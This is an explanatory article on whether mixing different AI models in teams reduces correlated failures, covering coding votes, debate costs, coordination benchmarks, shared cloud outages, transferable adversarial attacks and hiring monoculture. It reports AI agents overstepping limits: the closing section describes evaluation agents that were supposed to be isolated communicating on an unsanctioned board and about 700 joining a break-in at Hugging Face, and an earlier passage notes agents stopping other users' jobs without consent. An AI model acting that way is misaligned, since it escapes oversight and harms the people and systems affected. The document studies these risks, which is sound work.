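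The other main figure, 11,844 groups with no failures, is also due in large part to good individual programs. In 10,296 of those groups, at least two members never failed on their own. The 27 faultless programs included all eleven Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests. A team that happened to use Codex would have gained nothing from a vote on these inputs, and it could have lost by adding two versions with the circle mistake. For a team without that luck, a vote does give some protection against picking a terrible program. Heavier testing would also have exposed the worst version quickly, since it failed on about one in every hundred inputs.

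### Twelve models and 224 problems

Results from a single specification may not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then counted a group of programs as correct on a problem only if its majority vote passed every remaining test.

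Single programs were correct 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. The researchers also calculated how much of the possible gain each group realised:

share realised = (group's score − members' average score) / (score if failures were independent − members' average score)

For groups of five, the share was 0.44, which implies that independent failures would have raised the score to about 95%.

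| What varies within a group of three | Share realised, varied | Share realised, all the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Programming language | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Prompt | 0.44 | 0.41 |

All twelve models achieved more of the possible gain when grouped with other models than with further copies of themselves. This is some of the clearest evidence that a different model adds something that another attempt by the same model doesn't. Single-model groups still had a higher raw score (92% compared with 90%), because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so made up more of those groups.

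No combination of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which scored 98%. The best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 97% in groups of three. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise teams to test the strongest single model before building a group.

Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The researchers' correlation score, which is 0 for independent failures, rose from an average of 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurs because the score grows with the number of tests. Two programs that fail identically would score 3 on the ten ordinary tests but about 4.4 on the 21 or so edge cases. As standard correlation coefficients, the averages would be roughly 0.7 and 0.8, a much smaller increase.

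In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, contrary to the trend that Kim's and Goel's teams found. This may be because only weaker models make certain simple errors. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. The study left out the largest current models, so it can't show whether the pattern continues among them.

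The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different failure patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Voting can still help when one misconception makes programs fail on different inputs, but that benefit depends on the inputs, and 16 failure patterns in testing may not come from 16 independent faults.

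### When writing a version is cheap

Coding agents have made extra versions easy to write, but every version still has to run on every input, and someone has to update them all when the requirements change. Comparing their results can also be difficult, because correct programs may disagree. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where a program may correctly stop either one. If two programs choose different trains, the system has to settle on one choice. Designers can make the versions agree at fixed points during execution, but each point limits how different the programs can be.

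The clarity of the specification matters more than the number of versions. In an early reactor protection experiment that Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing did. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the misunderstandings. Human teams can reduce misunderstandings by asking questions, and teams in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 each. A coding agent given a single instruction may pick one interpretation and continue without asking.

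*An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) is one of the few studies to compare voting and run-time checks directly with testing, code reading and automatic analysis. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, which covers the same subject, concludes that voting among untested programs may not improve reliability enough where reliability is important. But testing has a similar weakness. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite work on eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. A model that confuses the two circles could easily put the wrong answer in its own tests.

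More random tests would have been a good way to catch the agents' circle mistake, provided the expected answers were right. If a fault affects 419 inputs in a million, 200 random tests will miss it 92% of the time, but 10,000 will miss it only about 1.5% of the time. Ron and colleagues had a reference program to supply the answers. Extra versions are most useful when a team doesn't have one, as most don't. The team can run the versions on the same random inputs before release and investigate every difference. This is called back-to-back testing, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance. Bishop reports that it found 31 of 33 distinct faults in one project.

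Back-to-back testing can expose a mistake that would win a vote among the same three programs. In 85% of the groups where the circle mistake wins the vote, the third program doesn't make that mistake. The system would overrule that program in operation, but in testing its disagreement would lead a person to the fault. The team could then correct the program or the specification and release a single version. Neither voting nor back-to-back testing helps if the specification describes the wrong behavior, because versions that follow it correctly will all agree. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on diverse software may bring only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

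## Counting the cost of coordination

Independently written programs don't interact until the vote, but the agents in most AI teams also read one another's work, divide up tasks and wait for replies. This adds overhead, some from having several agents and some from the agents being different models. To separate the two, a designer can run the same tasks with one model alone, with a uniform team and with a mixed team.

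The code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows how much money and time a second agent adds, and how using a different model changes that. When Codex wrote the programs, a second Codex as reviewer added $0.12 and 29 seconds per task. Using Claude as the reviewer instead added another $0.13 and 44 seconds. When Claude wrote the programs, a Codex reviewer was a cent cheaper and 18 seconds faster than a Claude reviewer, but it broke more programs than it repaired. A different model can therefore save money and time but still not be worth using because of the errors it introduces.

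| Cost | What to record | What a different model can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | Input and output of every call, including instructions and messages that agents read again | Token counts that aren't comparable, because models split text differently |
| Money | The price of those tokens | Higher prices, and no discount for text that only the other model has already processed |
| Delay | Time from the request to the final answer | Waiting for the slower model |
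| Tool calls | Tests, searches and other programs the agents run | Repeated calls by models that work differently |
| Integration work | Staff hours spent on connecting, instructing and testing the agents | Separate instructions and accounts, and a new joint test whenever either model changes |
| New errors | Right answers that the system turned into wrong ones | Misunderstandings between models with different habits |

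*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a method for comparing agent teams with single models when both use equal resources. Researchers using it log tokens, money, delay and tool calls, and count thinking tokens and independent samples separately. They then compare these quantities one at a time, because adding them together would require a price for each second of delay.

Researchers should also report the designs they tried and dropped. In one simulation, none of 20 designs was really better than the baseline. An analysis that ignored the search across designs still showed an improvement 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for one that accounted for it.

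### The price of a debate

A debate among K agents over T rounds takes KT calls, each with a prompt and an answer. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the K−1 answers that the others have just given. If the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r

separate samples from one model. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls. In the second round, each reads two answers, or six in all, and with r = 0.5 these cost as much as three more samples. The debate should therefore have to beat a vote among nine samples. Five agents debating for three rounds cost as much as 35 samples, or 52.5 if they reread the whole debate in every round.

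The formula treats all tokens as equally expensive, but token prices differ between the models in a mixed team, so there it is better to compare costs in money. If a debate between three models costs 9 cents and one answer from the best model costs 1.5 cents, the debate has to beat six answers from that model.

The budgets needn't match exactly. A researcher has to give the single model at least as large a budget to show that debate helps, but if the single model does as well with a smaller budget, that is enough to show that debate doesn't help.

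Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' separate answers scored 74.7%, but after the agents read each other's answers and debated for two rounds, the score fell to 71.5%. Debate therefore lost about 3 of the nearly 8 points gained by voting on separate answers.

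An audit of nine published studies found the same tendency. Agent teams scored 0.042 lower on average (about 4 percentage points) than a single model given repeated samples or a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the lead disappeared once the single model could answer several times.

The average is not an estimate for agent teams in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one supplied 180 of the 516 team designs. Only two studies enforced a shared budget, and their average difference was small, at −0.012. In another study, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams were 2 points ahead.

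### What talk can add

Suppose three analysts read the same annual report and then discuss it. Nothing they say can contain evidence about the company that wasn't in the report. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this as an inequality:

I(Y; messages | shared evidence) ≤ I(Y; private evidence | shared evidence)

Here Y is the right answer, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another for someone who already has the shared evidence. If the agents have no private evidence, the right side is zero, so the messages can't reveal anything new.

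Debate can still help, because a model rarely makes full use of its evidence and a debate gives it more computation. But repeated sampling does that too, and it keeps the answers independent. In a debate, agents may abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. If p is the share of agents that are right, the change in one round is

change in p = (1−p)a − pb

where a is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The share moves towards a/(a+b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that is 67%. Agents that start at 50% improve to 55% in one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. Real agents probably respond to how many others disagree with them, which this model ignores, but it shows why debate can help weak models and harm strong ones.

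In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but debate much more clearly reduced disagreement. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A team that uses disagreement to decide what a person should check would therefore lose much of its warning signal, so it should record the answers given before the debate.

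Communication can help more when agents have different evidence, but they must share it. In another test, each of five agents saw only some of the clues, and the clues they all saw pointed to a wrong answer. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote among the five agents scored 7.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The agents mentioned all their private clues on only 6% of questions. One copy of the model that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. Larger models may share evidence better, but if all the evidence fits in one conversation, it makes sense to try a single model first.

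An outside check can also make debate worthwhile. In the example above, if automatic tests blocked nine out of ten changes from right to wrong, b would fall to 0.01, and the agents would move towards 95% instead of 67%.

Debate between different models might help because their training gives them different knowledge, which works like private evidence, but the results so far are modest. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined the Llama model with a Qwen model of similar size, which lowered the correlation between correct answers by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues found a larger gain in debate, but mostly because their uniform teams debated so badly.

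### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Many teams divide a job into parts instead of having every agent do all of it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. They ran up to nine models, each in every design, so the results mainly show the cost of having several agents. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

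| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

In financial analysis, agents can examine different sources at the same time. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams wasted effort dividing them among agents. For example, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could see both at once. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks.

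Coordination overhead, the extra work relative to a single agent, was 58% when the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. It was 263% when they debated, 285% when a lead agent directed them, and 515% with both debate and a lead agent.

In the study, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a lead agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated this amplification from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that coordination failures caused, not of how many tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because the program joined their outputs without a vote or any comparison.

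### Teammates from different developers

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much differences between agents hinder a team. Its benchmark, ALEM, puts a team in a survival game where agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act in the same step, or one agent to finish what another has started before time runs out. The mixed team had a warrior, a forager and a miner. On the hardest setting, a specialist always succeeded at its own kind of task, while the others succeeded 10% of the time.

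The researchers scored teams as a percentage of the maximum reward and compared each mixed team with the average of three uniform teams, one for each of its models. The mixed teams' total scores in this table are calculated from those averages and the published differences.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Basic tasks, change | Coordination, change | Total score | Total score, best member's uniform team |
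| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | +1.1 | −1.3 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemini, GPT, Gemma 31B | +2.0 | −2.9 | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemini, GPT, Qwen | +0.5 | −2.2 | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT, Gemma 31B, Qwen | +1.8 | −3.0 | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | −0.1 | −6.9 | 7.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | +1.0 | −3.3 | 9.5% | 15.4% |

All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of the uniform teams of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better than the uniform average on basic tasks. No mixed team did as well as three copies of its best model, even on basic tasks.

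Performance on basic tasks predicted coordination poorly. Three copies of GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% on basic tasks, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 4.2% on coordination, lower than several much smaller models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also reports that more capable models sometimes cooperate less, even when they are instructed to help and lose nothing by doing so. Clear procedures helped models that struggled to carry out the task, and small rewards helped those that understood the task but didn't cooperate.

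Talking was worth the effort in this game, since a Gemini team's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% without messages. Gemini used 36% of its messages to arrange the timing of actions, compared with 22% for Gemma. Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents in a mixed team may have to reconcile habits like these. They treat their results as initial evidence because they tested only six teams, most of them ten times, in one game. Two of those teams contained the same three models in different roles, and moving Gemini from warrior to miner raised the coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6%. A designer who tries only one assignment of roles could easily blame the models for poor results caused by the assignment.

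Identical agents can also have coordination problems. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same prompt chose between two services, and they had to split up to complete the most jobs. Sometimes all nine chose the same service and left the other idle. Different models might spread out more, but giving each agent a number and a rule for choosing a service would be a simpler fix.

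### Who checks the whole system

Coordination can also make a system less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Each built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the experiment measured how much safety each system gave up to save money.

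The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. Therefore, neither a model's general ability nor its results on other tasks can predict the gap on a new task.

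The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in a group kept to their own part of the program, and often none of them tested the whole. If one noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for news recommendations.

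Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. No team mixed models, so the problem comes from having many agents, and the experiment doesn't show whether mixing models would make it better or worse. But a reviewer from another developer who sees only one part of a program could miss the same safety problems.

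### Agents that serve different people

Agents may also have to share something with agents that work for other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings studied. In one, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinating agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

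Direct messages didn't always help. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information.

The best remedies were specific to the setting. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Claude teams of four and eight then beat the single coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the clinic, clearer booking rules raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single coordinator. Four programmers' agents that shared a queue for merging code also beat the coordinator once they had information on which changes mattered most and a lead agent that dropped the last change.

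GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, but users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk might not consider that an improvement. If a mixed team lets all its agents interfere with each other's jobs, it needs a rule about when they may do so.

### Cheaper models for easier roles

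Mixing models can also reduce costs. If one agent judges evidence and another only searches for it, the searcher may not need the stronger model. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with three agents that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. One decided whether the evidence was sufficient, one searched and one wrote the answer. In the uniform team, all three ran on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In the mixed team, the searcher and the writer ran on a Llama model with 3 billion, at a fifth of the price per token. The mixed team performed almost as well, with 41.8% lower cost and 31.6% less delay. However, the researchers had trained the agents for these roles, which a team that rents models usually can't do.

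In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) chose among existing models instead. Their method, UniMASO, searches for the best combination of model and instructions for each role. In their tests, it often assigned summarizing to smaller models, and reasoning and checking to stronger ones. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, with cost in millions of tokens weighted by price.

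| System | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform team of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, optimised instructions | 69.79 | 208.28 |
| Mixed team, UniMASO | 70.40 | 30.92 |
| One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, optimised instructions | 68.25 | 30.65 |

The mixed team cost 85.2% less than the uniform one and scored slightly higher. But a single agent with the strongest model cost about the same as the mixed team, so most of the saving came from avoiding an expensive uniform team. The mixed team scored about 2 points higher than the single agent, although the single agent did better on two of the five benchmarks. Cai and colleagues didn't report whether repeated sampling with the single agent would close that gap, which it might have done at a higher cost.

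These savings come from functional diversity, so they don't require models that make different errors. A team could look for them among one developer's large and small models.

The savings depend on integration work. When the researchers optimised the instructions first and chose the models afterwards, the average score fell from 70.40 to 66.39 and the cost doubled, probably because instructions written for one model didn't suit the next. The joint search used 206 million weighted tokens, more than the 155 million needed to run the finished team on all five benchmarks. A company that handles thousands of similar requests a day would soon recover the cost of the search if it currently runs a large uniform team. If it currently uses a single agent, it would save almost nothing, so the search would be worthwhile only if it led to better answers.

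## Outages, attacks and misconduct that reach several models at once

A company that pays for a backup model needs to know which failures the backup would survive. It can run a stress test by picking a specific shock, such as a failed data centre, and working out which of its models it would affect. The company then switches to the remaining models and checks that the work still gets done.

Suppose a company normally uses developer A's model, with developer B's model as a backup and a small openly available model on its own computers. A and B rent chips in the same data centre, but only A's traffic passes through a particular network company.

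| Shock | A's model | B's model | Model on the company's computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's software fails | down | works | works |
| The network company fails | down | works | works |
| The data centre fails | down | down | works |
| The company loses its internet connection | down | down | works |
| The company's server room loses power | works | works | down |

For these shocks, the response diversity that counts comes from where the models run and how requests reach them.

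### Two outages

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, made ChatGPT unavailable. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that Claude apparently had problems too. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that day may have run into the same fault, even though the two models come from rival developers.

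In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a configuration file, pushing it over a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines, so the fault spread across the network. Traffic was mostly flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were normal after nearly six.

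Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which received the same bad file but kept running. It gave every visitor a score of zero on a test that separates people from bots. Customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing, but those who used it to block bots turned away many real visitors. The older version responded differently to the bad file, but for some customers it replaced an obvious outage with an error that was harder to notice.

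Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down. A team that had to change a setting there to reach its backup would have been unable to switch. The stress test should therefore include switching to the backup without help from the supplier whose failure is being simulated.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that all three services rarely go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about 34 minutes, though error rates later rose again. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its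 Memphis computing centre, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). So one company can depend on another developer's data centre, and a customer may have no way of knowing. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, and failures can coincide by chance. During the Cloudflare outage, the company's status page, which ran entirely on other companies' systems, also went down. Some engineers suspected an attack, but the timing was a coincidence.

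### How much a second provider helps

If two providers are each down 1% of the time, a company that relies on one of them loses about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If they instead share a network that fails 0.1% of the time, and each is still down 1% of the time overall, both are down at once for about 9.5 hours a year. That is about eleven times as long as with independent outages, but the backup still covers almost 90% of the hours the company would otherwise lose.

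So a backup is still worth having even if it shares a supplier with the main model. But the company has good reason to ask where the backup runs, and perhaps to keep a third option for urgent work. A smaller model on the company's own computers or a procedure that people can follow by hand may be enough.

The backup also has to be ready in time. A company that needs an hour to switch would have gained nothing during OpenAI's first disruption that day, but over two hours of service during the longest of Grok's. The backup may also be overloaded, because other customers of the failed service are switching too. Cloudflare had a similar problem after it repaired the main fault, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard.

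The company should run a day's real tasks through the backup model and compare the results with the company's normal standard. Checking only that the backup responds is too easy a test, because instructions written for one model may not suit another.

### The insurer's view

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published the report *The AI resilience challenge* on 23 November 2026. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (University of St. Gallen, 2026), warned that AI failures could spread across entire industries. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the two ways this could happen, according to the report. Concentration means many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption stops them all. Correlation means separate systems behave alike, perhaps because of shared training data, and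 make the same bad decisions while everything is running normally.

A company can look for concentration by asking its suppliers what they depend on. A list of suppliers doesn't show whether models tend to fail together, so the company has to test the models jointly to find out.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI-related claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 companies depend on one system that fails in one year out of a hundred, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 companies claim at once in the year the system fails.

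Zurich's position also affects how reliable the report is as evidence. Of the 50 people interviewed for it, 36 were Zurich executives. The report suggests that especially large losses may need schemes that combine public and private money, which would limit what insurers have to pay. The report doesn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The report's main example of a shared dependency, a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, didn't involve AI.

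The report lists early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable, including higher premiums and more exclusions. The market hadn't clearly reached that point. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that several insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than excluding it.

Zurich advises organisations to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override a system's decisions or switch to an alternative. This advice doesn't depend on how common such failures are.

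### The same bad record

Models running normally in separate data centres can still fail together if someone gives them all the same faulty input. Suppose a record can be wrong in four ways, one of which fools every model while the other three fool none. If eight models receive randomly chosen versions of the record, each model fails 25% of the time. When each model's version is chosen separately, all eight almost never fail together, but when they all receive the same version, they all fail whenever one does.

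Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested eight routes, each a particular model reached through a particular provider, on tasks that included arithmetic and extracting information from text. In one condition, all the routes received the same corrupted version of a record. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. A route succeeded only if it flagged the error, identified what was wrong and supplied the correction in the required format.

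| Result on 1,677 records | Separate corruptions | Same corruption | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of routes that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 points (−0.12 to 1.45) |
| Records on which all eight failed | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 points (0.95 to 3.82) |
| Records on which at least four failed | 69.65% | 68.99% | −0.66 points |

The average barely moved, but the number of records that no route repaired rose from 77 to 117. A company that tracked only each model's accuracy would have missed this increase. The share of records on which at least half the routes failed fell slightly, so not every kind of joint failure increased.

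The shared corruption explains only part of the joint failure. If the eight routes had failed independently, they would all have failed on at most 1.5% of records (0.5923 to the eighth power). Even with separate corruptions, they all failed on 4.59%, presumably because some records were hard to repair however they were corrupted.

The study did not meet its own standard for a confirmed result. Zinner weighted every record equally, although the plan called for weighting each group of records equally. The study skipped a planned check on whether there would be enough usable data, and that check would have failed. Zinner made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis and did not adjust for making several of them. The main analysis also found that failed repairs were more concentrated on the same records when the corruption was shared, but it found no clear change in how often the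 routes overlooked the same errors or got the same final answers wrong. Because the required format was strict, a route could give the right final answer and still count as having failed.

Zinner's earlier study of 395 models also included smaller experiments with shared errors, but these give the idea only weak support. Zinner found a modest effect of shared wrong evidence in an older group of nine models, and no clear effect in a newer group of six.

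Replacing one model service with another may be a better use of money than giving each model its own source. Zinner predicted that varying the sources would do more to keep the models from failing together, but in two tests replacing the service did more. Each replacement changed the provider and other details along with the model, so the tests don't show which of these helped. A team with one search system and two models could try both changes on its own documents, using records it has deliberately corrupted.

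### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker chooses the bad input, so the models are unlikely to notice it easily. If an attack designed for one model also works on a second, the second adds little protection.

Attacks developed on one model can also work on others, but success rates vary widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on openly available models that also worked on several companies' closed models. They worked especially well on OpenAI's models, possibly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's output. If that explanation is right, a buyer who avoids models trained on each other's answers also gains some protection against attacks. The models tested are long out of date, so these success rates are no guide to current ones.

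In Zinner's earlier study, a severe conflict between instructions made joint failure among models 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner presents this as proof that such a conflict can make models fail together, not as an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

A team therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one model will succeed or fail against the other. The team can have security specialists test the pair it uses. It should also limit what either model can do without a person's approval, because that limit still holds if an attack gets past both.

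### When many employers use one model

A shared model can do damage without an outage or attack if many organisations use it to make decisions about the same people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that employers can end up with worse staff after they all adopt the same, more accurate hiring algorithm.

For example, suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A firm's own recruiters rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm available to both firms is more accurate, ranking the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

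| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Yet their chances fall from 44% to 42.5%. When the two firms use separate recruiters, the second firm often hires the good candidate if the first overlooks her, but when both use the algorithm and it ranks her last, both miss her.

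If employers all use the same model, one mistake by that model can shut an applicant out everywhere. Using different models should help, and Kim and colleagues tested how much with the résumé ratings they had collected from 20 models. In their simulation, up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest.

If all 20 firms used one model, they would interview the same people and all reject the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants were still rejected by every firm, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power) if the firms' decisions had been independent. The share rejected by every firm was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when firms chose among the newest models from five companies, but both differences were small compared with the effect of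 a single shared model.

The simulation offers some support to both sides. Mixing models removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left about sixty times as much as independent decisions would. The 0.3% rate under independent decisions is a poor target, because firms that pick applicants at random also interview unsuitable ones. If every firm judged applicants perfectly, all of them would choose the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would again get no interview. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable when résumés are a bad fit. The harm is to people whom the models wrongly reject, and the exclusion rate doesn't distinguish them from people rejected for good reason.

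In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024), who also worked on the hiring simulation, replied to the monoculture argument. Firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so a shared model changes who gets hired more than how many. When firms agree about applicants, their favourites receive several offers and can take the one they like best. The other firms then move down the list. When firms disagree, their offers reach more applicants, and an applicant may have to accept the only one she gets.

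Kim and colleagues checked this with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. On average, hired applicants got employers they liked better when all the firms used one model. But a shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms decided independently and at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent only one, compared with about twice as likely when all the firms shared a model.

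The firms, however, did worst with a single randomly chosen model, which was the least likely to get the best applicants hired. They did best with the newest models, which were more accurate than random models even though their errors overlapped more. The benefit to applicants is an average over those who found a job. Someone whom a shared model underrates doesn't benefit, and will probably be underrated again the next time she applies.

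### Misconduct in a crowd of similar agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 joined the attack. Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare and warn that near-identical agents "can fail as one".

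Their warning suggests that a more varied population would have contained more dissenters. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, someone would almost certainly hear about the plan. But if the agents are copies of one model in similar situations, and that model tends to go along with the plan, more copies add few objections. Agents built on another model might report the same plan.

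A mixed population of models could also misbehave more often. Suppose model A goes along with an unsanctioned plan in 2% of situations, and model B in a different 2%. A company running 1,000 copies of A would see misconduct in 2% of situations, with all 1,000 agents taking part. With 500 copies of each model, it would see misconduct in 4% of situations, with 500 agents taking part each time. The mixture is safer if the other 500 agents report the plan or are needed for it to succeed, but more dangerous if a few agents can do serious harm on their own.

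An agent that merely stays out of an attack may not do much to stop it. By METR's figures, roughly 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, and it went ahead anyway. Such agents could also fail to raise the alarm because each feels less responsible when others could do it.

Tieman and Markou tested models only on benchmark questions and left tool-using agents for future work, so their experiments don't test the argument about dissenters. Two models that make different mistakes in science might still both join an attack.

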